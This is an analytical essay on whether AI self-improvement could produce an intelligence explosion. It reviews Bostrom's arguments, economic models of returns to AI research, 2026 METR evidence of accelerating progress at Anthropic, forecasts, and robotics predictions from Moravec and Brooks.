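Biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI could each radically change the human condition, so a plateau would require all three to fail. They are unlikely to all fail for unrelated reasons, but a shared weakness could stop them together. Bostrom considers one such weakness, based on Joseph Tainter's theory that societies keep adding bureaucracy and infrastructure until the burden outweighs the benefits. He replies that it is unclear whether posthuman technologies would need a more complex society than today's.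 They might, though, since making an advanced chip already takes many companies in many countries.

This part of his argument supports posthumanity better than a singularity. If AI hit a permanent barrier and medicine did not, people might still live for a thousand years, but there would be no intelligence explosion. Someone who doubts the singularity therefore needs to find an obstacle only on the routes to machine superintelligence, which is less than Bostrom demands of people who believe in a plateau.

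Bostrom also considers whether humanity might deliberately stop, and argues that such a decision would have to be global and permanent to produce a plateau.

### Whether a long enough wait makes it inevitable

Bostrom thinks that the longer the period we consider, the less likely civilisation is to remain within the narrow range we now call the human condition. If it had a 2 per cent chance of leaving that range each century, it would have about a 13 per cent chance of still being within it after 10,000 years, and about a one in 600 million chance after 100,000 years. On these assumptions, civilisation is very likely to stay within the range in any given century but almost certain to leave it eventually.

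The result holds only if the chance of leaving the plateau does not shrink too fast. If that chance is 10 per cent in the first century and halves every century after that, civilisation has about an 81 per cent chance of staying on the plateau for ever. Bostrom states this qualification for recurrent collapse, but it applies equally to a plateau. He also describes how a plateau might come about, with a very stable political system using new powers of surveillance and control to preserve itself.

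A shorter chapter, also called "The Future of Humanity", explains why such a system might last. Bostrom describes a singleton, a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level. In the past, when a country adopted policies that stopped its growth, others kept developing and eventually conquered it or forced it to reform. A singleton would have no outside competitor, so the competition that Vinge thought would make a singularity certain would no longer exist. New technology might also protect the singleton from revolt.

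A civilisation that leaves the plateau may not become posthuman. If each century brought a 1 per cent chance of posthumanity and a 1 per cent chance of extinction, civilisation would almost certainly leave its present range eventually, but would have only an even chance of becoming posthuman. The cumulative probability of each outcome rises with time, as Bostrom says, but neither has to approach certainty. He adds that a posthuman civilisation might later revert to a human condition, whereas extinction is permanent.

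In Bostrom's long-run view, humanity will very probably transform its condition at some point if it survives, keeps doing research and never settles into a permanent political order. Even if these three large conditions hold, only change is close to inevitable, not a singularity, because the transformation could be gradual.

### What this says about the present century

The conjecture has no deadline. Bostrom asks sceptics whether they doubt that a technology is feasible or only that it will come soon, and whether they think it still won't exist in 50, 200 or 10,000 years. This is a good question, but people who expect a singularity need to answer it too. Superintelligence would confirm the conjecture equally well in 2030 or in the year 12,000, and no number of disappointing decades could refute it. The conjecture is therefore a reply to people who say "never" because progress has been slow,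 but it can't be used to predict a date.

In a note, Bostrom observes that the expected date of the singularity had been moving later by roughly one year every year. By his count, Good had placed it 35 years ahead, Vinge 30 and Kurzweil 40.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom finds much the same pattern in forecasts of human-level AI, which people have often predicted was about twenty years away since the 1940s. He suggests that twenty years is near enough to attract attention but far enough off for several unknown breakthroughs to happen first. It may also be about as long as a forecaster's remaining career, which limits the harm to their reputation if they are wrong. He takes these failures to show that the pioneers underestimated the difficulty, not that human-level AI is impossible. How much of the difficulty remained is left open.

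The history in the same chapter helps clarify what it would mean for research to "effectively cease". Interest in AI collapsed in the 1970s, when early programs failed on larger problems, and again in the late 1980s, when hand-coded expert systems proved expensive to maintain. Funding fell, and private investors began to avoid anything labeled "artificial intelligence". But technical work continued, and the neural networks that became popular in the 1990s belong to the same family of methods that leads the field today. The current boom could also end in an investment bust, which would probably resemble these episodes. Such a bust might matter a great deal to someone who expected superintelligence by 2030, but it would be a minor interruption on the timescale of the conjecture.

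In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also drops the word "singularity" and writes about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence instead. He complains that people have used the word "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it has acquired an aura of techno-utopianism. He acknowledges that charts of economic growth might persuade some readers that another great acceleration is coming, but says his own case does not rely on "curve-fitting exercises". This sets him apart from Kurzweil, whose charts he had already criticised in 2009. If the trend in computing costs flattened, Kurzweil's 2045 date would lose its main support, but Bostrom's question about what happens once a machine can do AI research would remain.

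The best-known image from that chapter compares AI progress to a train and human-level intelligence to a railway station called Humanville. The train may rush past the station because nothing about the human level makes it a natural stopping place. This explains why AI might not stay at our level for long, but it does not establish that AI will reach that level or how fast it will be improving if it does. The speed depends on whether each improvement increases AI's research ability by more than it increases the difficulty of finding the next one.

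### The charge of technological determinism

Some readers think Bostrom treats all this as settled. Maciej Cegłowski (2016), a software developer, said in his talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People* that *Superintelligence* presents an intelligence explosion as "inevitable given a set of modest assumptions". That claim is still conditional, so the disagreement is over how modest the assumptions are. Bostrom says in the book's opening chapter that the prospect would deserve serious study even if its probability were fairly small.

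In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024), who study catastrophic risks, make a deeper criticism. They trace an influential school of thought largely to Bostrom and accuse it of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. They cite the completion conjecture as an example. In their view, researchers who think this way treat dangerous inventions as almost beyond human control, asking how to develop the safer technologies first and rarely asking whether people could stop the dangerous ones.

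Cremer and Kemp offer counterexamples to the conjecture. People used steam engines in ceremonies for centuries before they used them for practical work. In the early Industrial Revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired engines, but factory owners chose steam because it let them build in towns, where desperate workers were plentiful. This is good evidence that social conditions shape which technology people adopt and when. But the conjecture is compatible with that, as Bostrom's remark about re-running history shows, and people did eventually get powerful engines.

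Weather modification is a more difficult case for him. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and Cremer and Kemp argue that an international convention in the 1970s then curtailed further research. Sandberg also considers the convention one of the more successful bans, but he notes that the technology was limited and unreliable, and that militarily useful weather control still doesn't exist. Governments may have found it easy to give up something that barely worked. Half a century is also a short time for testing a conjecture about all of the future, but the conjecture is very hard to test if its defenders can always ask for more time.

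The best reply to the charge is that a process can be hard to stop without having a will or logic of its own. Sandberg writes that his pessimism about bans "does not assume technological autonomy". Many separate people and organisations develop technology, and in any large group some will want what the others have rejected. If each of a thousand laboratories independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of honouring a ban in a given year, the chance that all of them would honour it is only about 37 per cent. Each laboratory chooses freely, but the overall result is still fairly predictable, and better enforcement could change it. Sandberg says that the danger of world-ending inventions is a good reason to try to stop the conjecture from coming true.

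That answers the philosophical charge better than the practical one. Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear whether determinism in this school is a description or a preference. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, even if humanity lives on comfortably. Someone who regards stopping as a disaster may not look very hard for ways to do it. That is a reason to check his arguments about feasibility against the work of people who would welcome a halt, though his arguments may still be right.

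### Whether and when to build it

Bostrom's recent statements make sense only if people have some influence over the outcome. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a post on LessWrong, describes an interview with the website UnHerd in which he mostly discussed the risk that AI could destroy humanity. He then said it was unlikely but possible that people would become so worried that they never built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in all areas, which he thought would be a tragedy. In 2025 he told *The London Standard* that the world seemed to be "on the track towards" AGI and that the speed of recent developments had impressed him (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*).

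Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people should launch superintelligence if they care only about people alive today. He compares the decision to that of a patient with a fatal illness considering a risky operation, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. He assumes that an average person has 40 more years to live without it and 1,400 with it. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

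That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When waiting makes the technology safer, the model weighs the people who die during the delay against the reduction in risk. These are the delays that maximise life expectancy according to his basic formula:

| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
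| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

In the model, one person in forty dies during each year of waiting. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent of its current level each year, a year's delay lowers it by only half a percentage point, which is not worth the deaths. If it falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year, the first year's delay lowers it by five points, and waiting is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 19 per cent.

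These results depend heavily on whose interests count. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would make extinction far worse. In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. The paper does not recommend a policy, but it suggests "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developing AGI quickly and then perhaps pausing before full deployment for some months or a few years, during which researchers can study the actual system.

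Bostrom thinks that the date when AGI becomes possible may be hard to change by much, because it depends largely on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. The pause afterwards may depend more on deliberate choices by company leaders or governments. But he worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might decide to wait a little longer, and their successors might do the same.

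Bostrom writes that competition would probably prevent such endless postponement, but he is more concerned about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing. Either would resemble the singleton he described in 2009, and could prevent superintelligence from ever arriving even though people know how to build it.

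## When self-improving AI speeds up and when it slows down

If laboratories build AI that can do AI research and nobody makes them wait, how fast AI then improves depends on how hard each further improvement is. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Bostrom replied in 2009 that positive feedback is not enough. A more intelligent machine is better at designing its successor, but that task may also be harder because earlier machines have already made the easiest improvements. Progress speeds up only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of improving it.

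The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out an assumption that would support Good's argument. His proportionality thesis, which Cunningham (2026) quotes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose every machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After fifty generations, the machines are about 117 times as intelligent as the first. But the thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If the first successor takes a month to design and each later one takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, fifty generations take about 3,800 years.

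In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake" that could cause such delays. The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to get any further, so understanding advances more and more slowly. Allen and Greaves were answering Kurzweil, and they thought a singularity might happen one day but not by 2045. Their argument about the brain has lost much of its force, because engineers built today's AI without first understanding the brain.

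There is good evidence, though, that advances in a field tend to require more research effort over time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that keeping up with Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because the industry hired more researchers. This growing difficulty therefore slows progress only if the research workforce stops growing, and AI might expand that workforce faster than any employer could by hiring.

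### Bostrom's equation

In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the contest between ability and difficulty as an equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further improvement takes. People supply nearly all the effort at first, but a capable enough system could supply most of it.

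Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*, which gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. If recalcitrance rises as *I*², the rate is proportional to 1/*I*, and intelligence grows like the square root of time. In the table, which also includes two intermediate cases, every case starts at an intelligence of 1 and an initial growth rate of 100 per cent a year.

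| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after *t* years | After 6 months | After 11 months | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | 1/(1 − *t*) | 2.0 | 12 | infinite after 1 year |
| Stays constant | *e*^*t* | 1.6 | 2.5 | about 22,000 |
| Rises as √*I* | (1 + *t*/2)² | 1.6 | 2.1 | 36 |
| Rises as *I* | 1 + *t* | 1.5 | 1.9 | 11 |
| Rises as *I*² | √(1 + 2*t*) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The feedback is positive in every row, since a more intelligent system puts in more effort. Yet in the last row the system takes nearly 50 years to reach an intelligence of 10 and about 5,000 to reach 100. The middle row meets the condition in Bostrom's 2009 wording, because intelligence grows faster than difficulty. Each year adds more intelligence than the last, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before. His condition is therefore enough for progress to speed up in absolute terms, but an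 explosion requires recalcitrance to fall.

Bostrom gave some reasons why AI might become easier to improve. Researchers might be held up by a single missing insight, and a machine that could read well might quickly absorb everything people have written. Developers have already used most of this second source of improvement by training their models on a large part of the internet.

A bigger problem with the equation is that intelligence has no agreed unit. Measuring it on a logarithmic scale turns the curve in the exponential row into a straight line. To find out which row describes AI, researchers need a measurable quantity.

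### The economists' version

Economists track the efficiency of algorithms, which doubles when developers can train a model to the same standard with half the computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

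They start from a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. In one common form it is

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *b*) × *L*^*c*

where *A* is efficiency and *L* is research labour. The exponent *b* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The exponent *c* measures how much a larger workforce speeds things up, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The ratio *r* = *c*/*b* is the returns to research effort. Roughly, it is how many times efficiency doubles when the cumulative research put into it doubles.

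With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as the easy ideas run out. If AI does the research, *L* can grow with *A*, because doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*c* − *b*). This rate rises over time if *c* is greater than *b*, or equivalently if *r* is greater than 1.

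Take *b* = 1 and a first doubling that lasts 12 months:

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | The tenth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% less time than the last | 5.8 years | 3.4 months |
| 1.0 | the same time | 10 years | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 15% more time than the last | 20 years | 3.5 years |

At *r* = 1.2, efficiency would double infinitely many times in about 7.7 years. This is an explosion in the mathematical sense, but it starts slowly, with the first three doublings taking more than two and a half years. At *r* = 0.8, progress slows down, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in 20 years. A fixed human workforce would need about a thousand years for the same gain under these assumptions. AI that does its own research could therefore transform the field without an explosion.

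Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI capabilities that keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Other writers use the term for less extreme growth. In a 2025 essay that Cunningham quotes, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill mean several years of AI progress within one year, which could happen even if capabilities stay finite.

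### How large *r* is

When progress and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the first rate divided by the second. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs (staff and computing for experiments) both triple every year. That gives an *r* of 1, exactly on the border. They call their calibration very rough, and the estimates they collect from other researchers would move *r* far in either direction.

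| Efficiency grows per year | Research inputs grow per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining at small scale) | 3 times | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining at the largest scale) | 3 times | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 |
| 3 times | 2 times | 1.6 |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 3 times | 2.1 |

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for the research group Forethought, gave a similarly wide range of 0.4 to 3.6 in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), with a central estimate of 1.2. They thought that once AI could replace all of a company's researchers, it would probably make more than three years of progress in one year, but they put the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20 per cent.

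Better statistics would narrow these ranges only partly. Companies publish how many people they employ but not how many of them do research, and data on how much computing went into each model are poor after 2024. But the division works only while growth is steady, and an explosion would end steady growth. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that runs AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now rising much faster, figures from the steady years may no longer describe the present.

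AI does not yet do all of the research, so a 1 per cent rise in efficiency currently raises research effort by less than 1 per cent. The size of that increase is the second number to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues measure it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If *r* is 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort for progress to sustain its own acceleration, so each point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

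They estimate that each extra point makes engineers at most about 9 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model of 2026, scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, and at that rate a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. Staff probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure may well be lower.

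If *r* is about 1.8 or more, a gain of 9 per cent a point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, and one estimate in the table above is higher than that. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to writing most of the code. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. This evidence still doesn't support Good's "unquestionably", because the best current estimate puts the feedback below the threshold, though its margin of error extends above it.

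### Whether the loop needs more computers

The simple model assumes that research needs only labour. But AI research also requires experiments, which take far more computing than training the models the public sees. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same computers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

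How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one input can more easily replace the other. Suppose labour and computing start out equally important, and a laboratory then gets a thousand times as much labour but no more computers.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research |
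|---|---|
| 2 (labour replaces computing easily) | 266 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | none |

At 0.5, even infinite labour could at most double the research. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of computers would then be impossible, whatever the value of *r* was while labour and computing grew together.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing in AI research (the elasticity of substitution). Their first version treated all experimental computing alike and found that labour replaced it easily. Their second version accounted for the growing size of the best models and found that labour hardly replaced it at all. The second version reflects a real problem, because computing for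 the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of computers can run fewer and fewer full-size experiments. But engineers also learn a great deal from small models, and the first version fits that practice better. With four companies and about a decade of data, Whitfill and Wu could not tell which version was right.

Another dispute is whether new ideas can keep improving AI without more computers. A group led by Hans Gundlach found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that many improvements help only when developers have more computing to use them with. If so, new ideas would raise capabilities for a while on a fixed stock of computers, and then progress would stall. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have looked for ideas that work at large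 scale because they expected to have more computers every year. If they had not expected more, they would have had more reason to look for ideas that save computing, though nobody knows how many they would have found.

An experiment could settle more of this than further study of the past. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computers, then compare what they achieve. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the computing power. No company has published results from either.

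Even where AI speeds up research, the gain may be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other process still costs as much as before. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double its speed. AI does best where a computer can check the answer, so it may quickly find most of the improvements that can be checked this way and leave the rest to people. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A shortage of good training data could also end a growth spurt.

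The researchers don't claim that these obstacles will prevent a speed-up. Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR published their note on the paper (2026), in which they wrote, speaking for themselves, that the evidence for any one bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

### Whether AI progress has sped up

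METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks.

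This is a large change, but the doubling time has dropped only once so far, whereas Good described a wait that keeps shrinking. Progress might have moved from one steady rate to a faster one. Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth investigating is a large part of research. If AI stays poor at it, people will still have to do it, and their speed will limit the loop.

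The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at the AI laboratory Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

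Outsiders can't check that last figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR was studying a company whose supply of computing was still growing, so its finding is only weak evidence of what would happen if that supply were fixed.

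The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but they did by about the same factor in late 2025. Anthropic may just have adopted the same training method later. If AI research assistants were the main cause, one might expect progress in the industry's best models to have sped up twice, and it did not.

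Epoch AI, a research institute, also connects the earlier acceleration with reasoning models. It found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The exception was a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. METR itself thinks AI probably mattered less than other causes in late 2025, so the two accounts overlap. They differ about 2027, when a late change in training would leave Anthropic's models improving at their new, steady rate, while a feedback loop should make them improve faster still.

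### The puzzle of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the results for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

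In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks that much of this was a backlog. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model at the turning point as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI then applied two years of ordinary human research and a large amount of unused computing power within a few months, the curve would bend sharply even if AI did none of the research. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but it is a good explanation to rule out first because it requires no new mechanism.

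Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Conversely, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, mostly because o3 had more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful answers. Lorica uses this pair to argue against judging progress by loss alone (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

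Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a related point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that loss is an excellent research tool but leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. A sudden improvement in loss is therefore strong evidence about how one company pretrains its models, but much weaker evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

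### How much of the research AI does

According to company data in *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

The second figure is more relevant, since a person may have planned and checked every line of the approved code. But if AI took over 26 per cent of researchers' work and they still had to do the rest themselves, they could complete only 1.35 times as many projects at most. At 90 per cent the limit would be ten times as many, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last tenth of the work, which is probably the hardest part.

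Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that people are not such a strict bottleneck. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before they had AI. If coding used to take half their time, and every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. If instead extra code can partly replace other work, and coding counts for half of the result, eight times as much code would mean about 2.8 times as much research. Kwa's own estimate is above 2, though he says others at METR disagree.

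One reader objected that in his own work AI makes ideas easier to test, but good ideas turn up about as often as before. Extra code helps little if most of it tests bad ideas. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Respondents across the surveys said AI helps them more than it did a year ago, but the surveys do not measure how much faster laboratories make discoveries.

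Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

### What forecasters make of it

More than 20 researchers warned on 28 September 2026 that AI that automates AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and compress years of progress into months or less. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They tentatively extrapolated that AI could carry out months-long research projects by the middle of 2028, and that a single company could then run the equivalent of millions of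 top researchers. "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close," they added. They present the explosion as a possibility and want governments to act because they think the outcome is still open.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) questions the extrapolations by comparing them with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal use of AI. Projections from benchmark scores imply that the best models of September 2026 should complete tasks of about 27 hours with 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times the task length for OpenAI's internal work, roughly 12 minutes, and 177 times the one for Google's, roughly 9 minutes. Naam also finds that the task length for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

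Naam's figures are a strong reason not to treat a benchmark as a measure of ordinary work. METR had found something similar on a smaller scale in March, when maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed an automatic test. But the internal figures have problems too. Some of the tasks employees give AI may be impossible, and Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies, has not published comparable data. A 12-minute horizon at 80 per cent reliability could also still allow a large speed-up, because a company can run thousands of short tasks at once and discard the failures. Full automation would require AI to work alone for long periods, and Naam's comparison is best read as evidence that it can't yet do so.

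By contrast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded to METR's findings at Anthropic by predicting in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI that outperforms the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development. In August the most confident member of the group had given even odds of this happening before 2029. The earlier date relies heavily on METR's guess that AI causes most of the acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic merely caught up with an older training method, there is much less reason to expect such an AI so soon.

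Most forecasts made before those findings gave later dates or were less certain. In 2025, AI experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent. In February 2026, Kwa described a simple model, listed in METR's *Notes*, in which AI automates 99 per cent of AI research in about 2032. In May, Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. He and an Anthropic colleague, Marina Favaro, wrote this year that such self-improvement "is not inevitable", but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

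Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett put less weight on AI research, arguing in *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025) that AI will matter most by automating work across the economy. But they grant, in a passage Cunningham quotes, that a "software-only singularity" might become possible if AI automated its own software research, because better algorithms would let the same computers run more and more virtual researchers.

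## What robots and the physical economy would have to supply

If AI automated its own research, the first result would be better software in existing data centres. Some benefits could spread without new machines, for instance if AI designed a medicine that existing factories could make. But an economy that supplied ten or a hundred times as much food, housing, transport and care would need far more physical work than people can do. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to do that work and predicted when they would be ready.

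### Moravec's forecasts and his paradox

Moravec based his dates on computing power. In *Robot* (1998), he started from the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement, because engineers had written programs that did the same job. He estimated that the retina makes a million detections ten times a second and that a computer needs about a hundred instructions for each, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. In *Mind Children* (1988), he had estimated ten trillion, and expected a supercomputer to reach that figure by 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2030.

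*Robot* describes four generations of general-purpose robots:

| Expected around | Instructions per second | Comparable animal | What the robots can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 billion | lizard | chores that a programmer has spelled out |
| 2020 | 100 billion | mouse | learn from success and failure |
| 2030 | 3 trillion | monkey | rehearse a task mentally before trying it |
| 2040 | 100 trillion | human | reason about what they perceive |

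Cheap computing arrived earlier than forecast, but it evidently was not enough to deliver the robots on time. In 2023, NVIDIA's H100 chip performed about 25 trillion operations per second for every $1,000 of its price. That was seven years ahead of the 1988 forecast for a $1,000 computer and about eight times what Moravec's robots of 2030 would need, although the real lead is smaller because the chip's operations are simpler than the ones he counted. Yet companies that promised humanoid robots for the home still planned to have a person operate them remotely, according to Rodney Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026).

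Moravec himself observed in *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain has highly developed machinery for both. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because we are not very good at it.

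Moravec's paradox has held up well, since AI now proves famous conjectures while people still do most of the housework. Training data probably explains some of the gap. AI could learn to reason from existing text, but nobody has a comparable record of what fingers feel when they button a shirt. The paradox is about which skills machines acquire first, though, and Moravec still expected machines to acquire all of them by 2040.

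### Brooks's objections

Brooks started building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992. His company Rethink Robotics later delivered thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies to factories. He does not deny that machines could become as intelligent as people, but in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 issue on the singularity, he argued that they would improve gradually, generation by generation, so the singularity would be a long period rather than a sudden event.

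On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions, which he scores every year.

| Capability | Brooks's 2018 prediction | His assessment in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | between 2030 and 2040 | very slow progress on hands with fingers |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any American home | not before 2026 | no demonstration that copes with even one step |
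| Laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | not before 2025 | no demonstration, and no deployment likely this decade |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | not before 2028 | a few demonstrations of single tasks |

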